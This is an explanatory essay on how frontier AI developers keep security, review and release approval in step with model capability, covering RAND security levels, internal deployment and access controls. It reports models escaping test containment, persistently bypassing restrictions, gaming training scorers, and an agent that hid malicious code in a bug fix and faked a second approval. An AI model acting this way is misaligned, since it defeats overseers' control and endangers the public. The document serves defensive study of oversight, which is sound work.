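# Human oversight of AI companies: keeping security, review and release approval in step with model capability

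## What is being overseen, and what keeping pace means

Human oversight of AI companies is the work people do to guard powerful AI models, check what goes into them and what comes out, and decide who may use them. Most of it happens inside a few firms, called frontier developers, that train the world's most capable models or ones close to them. These firms include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governments and independent assessors have so far played a small part.

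Much of this oversight looks like security and quality control at any large software company. Staff control who can log in to which systems, review code before it goes live, test products and approve launches. Operational security means the everyday practices that protect a company's models, code, plans and systems against theft, exposure and misuse. A frontier developer differs from other software companies partly because the misuse can come from its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running commands and using software tools. The models it has to protect also keep changing, with a stronger one arriving every few months. The company's own engineers are usually the first heavy users of each new model.

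Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's security team had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". A new model, Claude Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the access rules and monitoring were not designed for. Engineers were also adding infrastructure so quickly that a fixed-size security effort would have covered a smaller share of it each month. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

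In that account, oversight fell behind because the company built a stronger model and used it more, even though nobody had loosened a rule. The fix largely left out the testing of models, especially by outside firms, and in July Anthropic disclosed that models under test had got into real computer systems.

### From training run to release

In pretraining, a computing cluster adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic scorer rewards good results. A task packaged with its scorer is called a training environment. Both the weights and the training methods are targets for theft, since a rival who learns the methods can train its own model.

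Training can also go wrong by itself. If a model can fool the scorer, training rewards the fooling. Anthropic found that training environments where a model can cheat, or must cheat to succeed, contribute a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers didn't intend. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were writing environments faster than reviewers could vet them. The company froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of them, and restored those only after repairing them. Part of the problem was that reviewers had dismissed a number of correct automated warnings as false alarms.

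During and after training, staff test saved copies of the model. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are the misuse filters, monitoring and access restrictions that limit the harm a model can do. Testers use this version because they learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to discuss weapons. A malicious employee would also want a model that doesn't refuse. Tests of hacking ability run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model from reaching anything else. Evaluation staff then compare the results with the company's capability thresholds, the levels of ability, such as substantial help with weapons, at which it has said that stronger protection is necessary. This process can fail if the model escapes the sandbox or, less obviously, if the tests underrate the model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical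 report published with that model in April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been late to find oversights that put it at risk of underrating the model.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, often before the public knows of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from a public launch. Outside customers get a model with refusal training and content filters, through a metered interface. Employees may get one with fewer restrictions and be able to change its instructions, and the model may be able to read private code, run programs on company servers and start new training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, covering only models that do privileged tasks inside the developer. Most of the danger comes from those tasks, since a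 model that edits the training code is a bigger worry than one that summarises meetings.

This stage lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists three bad outcomes that either a rogue employee or a misbehaving model could cause: sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse of the model from inside the company, and unauthorised copying of the weights out of the company. Responsibility is spread more widely at this stage than at any other, because managers grant permissions, security staff watch the logs, and every engineer who sets an agent to work is in effect its supervisor.

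Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. At Anthropic, specialists document the test results, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the latest risk report, a periodic written assessment of the dangers of a developer's models and the strength of its safeguards. A developer can also limit who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work. By August 2026 it also had a stronger model that staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

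Executives answer to a board, and the board and whoever elects it can tell everyone else to stop. At Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a trust of five people with no financial stake elects most of the directors, while a company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters.

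### How rising capability strains the people in charge

A more capable model is worth more to steal, so it attracts more capable attackers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, warned of intrusion by states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders, including people who might get hired under a false identity. RAND, a US research organisation, grades protection in security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system could plausibly stop. A company that stays at the same level while its models improve will eventually face attackers too strong for that level. Part of the April effort went into this problem. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access (permission held all the time rather than granted for one task) to systems that hold model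 weights. An attacker who takes over such an account gains access to those systems, and the weights they hold had become much more valuable.

The volume of work is a separate difficulty. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported from the same filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. At that rate, an engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need over 22 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed. Review coverage, the share of code, actions or other output checked by a person or by a system under a person's supervision, must therefore either fall sharply or depend mostly on machines. Anthropic has chosen to rely on machines. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude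 now leads a quarter of work*, reported that about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on its main internal platform in August, and that the company screened every action before it took effect. The screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That still leaves over 21,000 blocked actions, or about 700 a day, for people to examine if they want to review each one.

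Finally, the model itself can breach security. In an alignment risk update of April 2026, Anthropic described how a model that writes large amounts of critical code might use that access to skew decisions or plant security holes and exploit them. Harmful behaviour does not require malice. Anthropic concluded that the worst behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions came from attempts to finish an assigned task by unwanted means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it judged that those agents could plausibly have started small operations of their own without human knowledge, though not ones that would have been hard to shut down.

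Better behaviour on average does not remove this problem. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk, and compared it to a skilled mountain guide whose clients end up on more dangerous climbs. People give a reliable model more freedom and watch it less, and its methods become harder for a casual observer to follow. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that climbers choose their mountain, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane whose engine is the AI. The objection is fair about who bears the risk, but a failure that happens half as often and does ten times the damage is still worse overall.

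Easing one strain on oversight can worsen another. For example, if the company hands review to AI models because people cannot read everything, those models gain more access and more influence over what people see.

### Two rates

Oversight keeps pace when protection grows at least as fast as exposure. Exposure is the harm that the company or others could suffer if the company's people miss something. It rises as models become more capable, get more access and do more work. Protection is how much of that exposure the company's staff, rules and tools can handle.

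If exposure E and protection P are measured on a common scale, oversight is adequate at a given moment when P is at least E, and it keeps pace over a period when P rises by at least as much as E. A company with a wide margin can lose pace for a year before anything goes wrong, while a company that starts behind can keep pace and remain unsafe. If the margin P − E is shrinking at a steady rate, dividing the margin by that rate gives the time until it reaches zero. Anthropic's judgement in April was about how fast exposure and protection were changing.

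Reviewers can fall behind even if they stay just as diligent. In an invented example, a team can read 1,000 code changes a day. In January the agents produce 500, and output doubles every two months. By March the team is at its limit, and by July it can read only a quarter of the 4,000 changes produced each day. To keep reading everything for a year, the team would have to end it with 32 times its original capacity, which no company manages by hiring. According to Rai, the list-price value of Anthropic's internal Claude use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, about a doubling every month, while headcount took 21 months to grow a little over fivefold. Usage value is a crude measure of the amount of work that needs checking, and an even cruder one of danger, but the gap between its growth and that of headcount is very large.

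Protection can lapse even when volume stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of a long-running model that kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had given up, and succeeded. The company then paused internal access and rebuilt its safeguards. A sandbox that contains one model is only known to contain models about as able and persistent as that one. Similarly, detection latency, the time between a failure beginning and the company noticing it, may stay at one day while the damage that agents can do in a day increases.

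A company that is falling behind can raise protection faster or let exposure grow more slowly. The April reassignment of engineers was mostly an attempt to raise protection. Anthropic's chief executive has since argued for also slowing exposure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to slow the growth of capability so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", because he says AI now speeds up AI development. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but would achieve a lot now. Anthropic's share-offering documents disclosed one such slowdown, a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

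A developer that slows down alone may lose the lead to a competitor that does not, so Amodei's plan relies on coordination among companies and then among governments. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly, even as it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

The definition also lacks an agreed unit for either rate. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities. A company in that position can fall behind without being able to measure by how much.

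### Why release is too late a checkpoint

Many company safety policies have centred on testing a model and confirming that security is sufficient before releasing it to the public. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, was an early statement of what this approach misses. A powerful model can harm the public before it has any customers. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or an agent working inside the company may pursue a goal that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying its own weights out. METR granted that testing before launch suits products whose danger falls on the customer, as with crash tests for cars. It also pointed out that training is harder to undo than use. If a company withdraws a model from the public or from its own staff, the risks of that use end, but the weights still exist and could be stolen.

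At the time this was mostly an argument about what could happen, but by mid-2026 there were cases. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions, and acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed them. It had held a 24-hour review beforehand, its first of that kind, but its automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that both of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in July involved models that the public could not use. In that article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared them to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not on board.

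Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that control should rely mainly on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. They add that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour after deployment than it seems.

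OpenAI draws a more reassuring lesson from its own case. Before access widened, limited, monitored internal use exposed failures that its tests had missed. This is a good argument for internal deployment as a safety stage, provided that the use really is limited and monitored. Mythos Preview, however, went into widespread internal use after its one-day review. The argument about theft also needs some care, because Delaney and colleagues think an outsider would probably find an internally deployed model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. METR's point about theft concerns possession of the weights.

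Problems with an internal model are also harder for outsiders to detect. Kwon and Casper observe that such a model generates none of the complaints, independent research and press coverage that a public one does. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but companies file them privately and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices in them. Asking companies directly has not worked well either. In September 2026 the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that its reply to an earlier letter had left out how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier,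 Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with them.

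## Choosing a level of security for each level of capability

A company that wants its protection to keep pace with its models first has to decide how strong that protection should be. That depends mostly on who would want to steal the model and how hard they would try. A criminal gang will probably move on if one company is hard to break into, but an intelligence service that wants a particular model may keep trying for years.

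Security teams usually choose a level of security in private, and they have good reasons not to publish the details. But this means governments and the public can't tell what a promise of "strong security" means. RAND (2024) proposed a common scale based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists in government.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

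RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind one operation. It defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: one person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No weights on laptops; outside security reviews; guarded data centres |
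| SL3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also company insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that protect the weights during use; four independent layers |
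| SL5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state backing | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking staff into giving up their passwords. Others, some of which few companies plan for, include reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions and taking over the site by military force. RAND reported that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods somewhere.

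Experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. A defence against an attack belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks were infeasible for every class up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company can be well defended against criminals without having done anything about those eight.

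These scores are for a single attempt. If an attack has a 5% chance of working, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND estimated that the most cyber-capable countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all of these would be against AI companies.

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, its highest security level, than for SL4. It defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" most operations in the matching class, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations in its own class.

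A company also has to protect every route to the weights before it can claim a level. Good software defences don't stop a bribed employee, and an attacker can get around the protection on the main copy of the weights by stealing a forgotten copy from a poorly guarded server. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND's scale relates security measures to the attackers they would probably stop. RAND deliberately did not say which models need which level, so the company (or a regulator) has to judge how dangerous or valuable a model is.

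### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

The 2024 scale covers only the weights, but a competitor might gain more from the methods behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls these methods algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals the latest methods could skip years of that work.

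The two assets differ most obviously in size. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If a company limits the outgoing connection to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief needs about 230 days to send out a two-terabyte model. A 50-kilobyte note explaining how the company trained the model takes half a second, and an engineer who remembers the note doesn't need the connection. (The figures are illustrative, but the ratio is roughly right for any large model.) Participants in a 2025 workshop that RAND held for the study pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

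Ideas are also spread more widely than weights, which can stay on a few servers. A training method exists in code, documents, chat messages, slides for executives and many people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways of stealing insights. Six are new to the framework, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of a former employee. Even OC1 amateurs can use several of the 44, such as exploiting misconfigured systems and exposed passwords, because these rely on the defender's mistakes. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

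The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person knows only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attackers. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, researchers cannot work remotely, and the company may house them on site. Compartmentalisation is much harder on a research organisation than securing a file, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

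A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 if it thinks that attackers mostly want the weights. This can be reasonable, because stolen weights work at once, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But for a rival state that has all of these, the method may be worth more, because it will improve every later model too.

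Internal AI tools make compartments harder to maintain, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal restricted work to an employee without permission to see it. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, a compartment therefore has to restrict what agents can read as well as what staff can.

### What SL5 would take to build

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an early draft, version 0.1, of what a company would need to build. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. The draft adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls,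 and covers only the items that take longest to put in place.

They have in mind an AI company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it could accept extreme isolation more easily.

The design has two rings. The outer ring is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff develop models and AI-run experiments take place in confined environments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", the only systems that touch the protected weights. Each enclave stays within one building. The company must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs in an enclave, so engineers cannot experiment with code there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if every alarm failed. Larger transfers travel on encrypted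 physical media.

The protected rooms also follow the US government's rules for the most sensitive intelligence, with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against electromagnetic leaks, double-door entry and no wireless devices. The computer hosting an AI chip must not be able to access the chip's memory. Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, and higher levels require deeper vetting. Only people at the top level may enter the rooms unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. All data from outside goes into a separate holding area for screening, in case someone has planted material to corrupt a model.

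Thiergart and colleagues begin with the items that take longest, because a company cannot get them quickly in an emergency. Builders have to install most of the shielding during construction. Chip designers have to include the security features before a design goes to manufacture, so a customer who asks afterwards must wait for a later generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host's processor to isolate their memory, and the commercial threat models for such chips leave out physical attacks. Vetting people also involves a wait, and a private company cannot search government records as a clearance investigator can. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

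The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect planted data, and whether even two encryption devices in a row, from different makers, can secure a long-distance link against a state. If they can't, a company may be unable to train one model across several sites, because physical transfers would be too slow. This version contains no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model trying to escape, although many of the defences against spies would also apply. The design also doesn't cover serving the protected model to the public, because the network has no outside connection.

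### How company policies connect capability to security

Companies link security to capability in their published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such policies in December 2025, of which eleven covered the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds. The three policies below can be compared at a similar threshold, where a model starts to help people with little expertise cause mass casualties.

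| Company and policy | Threshold | Security it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, in effect from July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections |
| OpenAI, version 2, as of December 2025 | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Appropriate security controls" during development |
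| Google DeepMind, as of mid-2025 | Substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | SL2 |

The DeepMind row comes from an essay by one of the people behind the RAND scale, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. DeepMind had moved to version 3.0 of its framework by December 2025, and METR's excerpts show a differently worded threshold, so the SL2 target may have changed. If it still holds, DeepMind's promised protection would not extend to insiders or organised crime for a model that could contribute to mass killing. That target seems too low, a complaint also made in the essay, but outsiders can at least check whether DeepMind meets it. OpenAI's wording is stricter about timing, because it applies during development as well as at release, but it doesn't specify how strong the controls must be. According to the IFP essay, OpenAI had committed to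 no concrete security measures, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the company had broken its promise.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to mistake for RAND's SL3. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including a senior member of the research team. The two sets of measures overlap a good deal, but a company that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3.

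At higher thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can stand in for the few world-class experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" and promises at least ASL-3 for itself. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automating AI research crossed when its models can replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. It again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, with controls that bind even the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log and analyse all critical development work and to fund "moonshot" security research, which it had launched by April 2026.

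At this threshold, Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force differ by one security level. Anthropic wants assurance that even teams backed by top-tier states will not become significantly more dangerous by stealing the weights, and thinks SL4 would probably provide it. Thiergart and colleagues consider automated AI research the main reason to have SL5. RAND's definitions support the task force's position, since SL4 is meant to stop capable states' routine operations, and a model that can improve its successors would presumably attract their top-priority operations. Anthropic adds that the requirement should match the strongest plausible attacker who is not part of a credible international safety regime, so the level it asks for could rise.

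The split between plan and recommendation is recent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy in 2023 set required protections for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if those protections were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

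In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the reference to SL4 but thought that little in the new policy would bind the company. He argued that if the recommendations are what it takes to keep the world safe, then by Anthropic's own account anything less is not enough. Version 3.4 addresses this objection only where Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that has passed the AI research threshold. In that case, Anthropic will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It has not promised to reach SL4 in a close race, which is more likely.

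### When the protection will arrive late

Suppose a company expects its models to reach a dangerous capability in 12 months, and the necessary control, such as a shielded building with vetted staff, takes 30 months to put in place. If work starts today, the control will be 18 months late. To be on time, the company needed to start 18 months ago, when the capability was still 30 months away and probably looked speculative.

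Better forecasting would be of limited help, because the company should start building the control now in every case. The control takes 30 months to build, so it will be 24 months late if the capability arrives in six months and six months late if it arrives in two years. The worst policy is to wait until tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, because the control will then be the full 30 months late. Under many safety policies, companies risk this delay if they treat crossing the threshold as the signal to start building.

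The company could delay the capability. An 18-month delay would close the gap completely, but competitors may reach the capability first with weaker security. Amodei announced a shorter delay in November 2026, when he said Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks would cover about a thirteenth of the gap in this example.

A company can also proceed and admit the gap. Under a similar procedure in Anthropic's policy, risk reports must discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold in the industry-wide recommendations and, where relevant, whether the company meets the matching standard. If the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose similar risks, the board and the trust that elects most of its directors must both approve the report. Disclosure doesn't make the weights harder to steal, but it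 lets other people object and makes the problem harder for the company to forget. A company that chooses this course should also publish a completion date for the missing control, because otherwise the gap can last indefinitely.

The remaining choice is to use weaker controls in the meantime. The company could let far fewer people near the weights, limit the model to a small internal group, or cap the outgoing bandwidth years before the new building is ready. These controls help only if they cover the same route as the missing one. A bandwidth cap is a reasonable stopgap for weak network isolation, but it does little to replace vetting, because an employee working for a foreign service can still describe the training method to someone. For buildings, the IFP essay suggests a better stopgap, in which the government would fund small, highly secure sites that can run a model but not train one.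 These sites could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training.

A company would probably combine all three, starting with interim controls, then a delay for whatever they can't cover, and then disclosure of the rest. It should also begin the slow work for the threshold after this one. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, but says those that must climb several levels in a few years should start the slowest measures from the higher levels immediately. If 24 of the 30 months in the example are construction and recruitment that can go ahead before any decision to use the result, the company would need only six months' notice once that work was finished. This is the reasoning behind the task force's six-month target.

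The real timetable looks uncomfortably similar to the example. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei, who has said AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. If either is right, the capability that most needs SL5 could arrive before SL5 is an option.

### Where companies stand

Companies don't publish their RAND levels, so the available figures are estimates by people who work with the companies. Thiergart gave the most specific one in May 2025. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She made clear that this was her own estimate. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she talks to the companies' security staff, so she is better informed than most outsiders, but the task force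 also has an interest in showing that there is work left to do.

The IFP essay, from about the same time, was more pessimistic about the top of the scale. It judged that the United States was years from being able to protect AI systems against the most capable states, and that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against those states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already be using the measures at the lower insight levels. Their wording implies that nobody outside the companies has checked.

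Thiergart's estimate is a year and a half old. Companies have worked on security since then, and Anthropic reassigned engineers to it in April 2026, so the leading companies have probably reached higher security levels. But their models have improved too, so a higher level doesn't mean that security kept pace with capability. For the thresholds in Anthropic's policy, the relevant level is SL4, and there is little public evidence that any company has reached it.

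### Whether SL5 is worth attempting

Some experts think that SL5 would hold back research too much. Thiergart advocates SL5 but takes this objection seriously. She said that US security clearances are too slow for the industry, and that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce productivity to an unworkable degree. Many of the researchers are not US citizens, and hardly any would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She concludes that AI companies need new methods, with much simpler systems that leave less to defend, and should adapt government practice only where it fits.

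The IFP essay stresses that preparing for SL5 is different from adopting it. A company can order better chips, prepare a site and design a vetting process while its researchers carry on as before, and accept the restrictions only if a model turns out to need them. This is a good reply to the claim that preparing for SL5 slows research. However, the essay puts the cost of full-scale secure facilities in the tens of billions of dollars, and a company that pays this alone is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. That is the main argument for public money or a requirement that applies to every company.

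The option also doesn't change the eventual trade-off. At the RAND workshop on algorithmic insights, the participants who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be very expensive, and those who worried about the expense mostly accepted that strong security was necessary against the best attackers. They disagreed about whether the insights were worth protecting at that price. The insights behind a model that writes good marketing copy surely aren't. The answer is much less obvious for a model that can automate AI research, because a company or country could lose its entire lead if those insights were stolen.

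The other common objection is that no company can stop a determined state, so there is no point in trying. RAND's interviewees disagreed widely about this. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about hardware limits on outgoing data, which are central to the SL5 draft: some considered them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

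Strong security is worth the effort even if the pessimists are right about the few operations that a major power cares about most, because states can run only a limited number of such operations and have many targets. If stealing a model takes 1,000 specialists and several years instead of 100 people and one year, fewer states can do it, and those that can must give up something else. The thief also gets an older model, which matters a lot when a new one arrives every few months. Thiergart makes a similar argument about AI systems that might try to escape. She doesn't believe anyone can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

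## Controlling who and what can reach the model weights

Whether a company meets its target security level depends on routine decisions about which people, programs and machines can use which systems. Those decisions go out of date quickly when it keeps adding staff, servers and AI agents. Anthropic has published a partial list of its own measures. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, the company names ten controls on its weights, including hardware security keys, approved lists of software and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders don't know how well the controls work.

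### Listing what needs protection

Controlling access starts with an inventory, because a developer can't protect copies of a model it has forgotten about. The inventory should include the main copy of the weights, checkpoints saved during training, copies on the servers that handle customer requests, and helpful-only versions for testers. It should also cover training code, research notes, API keys (the codes that programs use to log in to a service) and every outside firm that holds any of these. Each entry needs an owner and a record of who and what can reach it.

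Keeping an inventory of weight copies and keys takes researchers little work beyond registering new copies, which software can mostly do for them. The inventory has failed if someone finds a copy or key that isn't on it. A company can search for unlisted copies and keys, for example by scanning its storage for files as large as a model, and count how many it finds each month.

An inventory also exposes assets that are safe only because they are hard to find. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, according to The Indian Express. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The repository's complexity may have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate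 repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all its code nor the model weights.

### Cutting standing access

With standing access, an engineer who once had to repair a weight server may keep the permission for years. With temporary access, the engineer requests permission for a particular task and loses it automatically a few hours later. Suppose 200 accounts have standing access and each needs it for three hours a week. A thief who steals one of those accounts can use it at any time, so the company has 33,600 account-hours of exposure a week, compared with 600 under temporary access. An attacker can still hide on an engineer's laptop and wait for the next approved session.

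Programs that can reach the weights need the same access controls as people. Automated accounts often keep the same password for a long time, and they have no colleagues who might notice odd behavior. If an AI agent has all the permissions of whoever launched it, a researcher with wide access creates another user with wide access for every task. Giving each agent its own identity with narrower permissions limits the damage it can do and lets investigators tell whether the person or the agent did something.

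Requiring approval for access can cause delays. If a training run fails at three in the morning, thousands of chips may sit idle until someone grants access, so companies usually keep an emergency route. Problems with access controls tend to show up first in how that route is used. If engineers use it every week, the normal route is too slow and they have learned to go around it. Permissions that nobody has used for months are another bad sign.

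### Requiring a second person

A few actions, such as copying the weights or changing the list of people who may read them, need a second person's approval as well as temporary access. This prevents one rogue employee, or a thief with one stolen account, from completing the action alone. Anthropic included this control, called two-party authorisation, in the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025.

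Two colluding employees can still get past a two-person approval rule, and so can anyone who controls two accounts. An AI agent tried using two accounts in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to ai.rud.is, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a real open-source project, then used another account to fake approval for the change. If agents can request sensitive actions inside a company, the approver should be a person who confirms on a separate device with a physical key.

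Requiring a second person's approval interrupts a colleague with each request and makes it hard to work alone at night. The rule is best reserved for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, because people who approve 60 requests a day stop reading them. If approvals typically take three seconds and nobody ever refuses one, the second person provides very little protection. The security team can measure this by submitting improper requests and counting how many are approved.

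### Blocking outbound traffic and verifying services

In its 2026 hardening drive, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Staff must allow each outside destination instead of listing the dangerous ones. This makes it harder for a thief to send out stolen files, for malicious software to contact its operator, and for an AI agent to reach unapproved sites.

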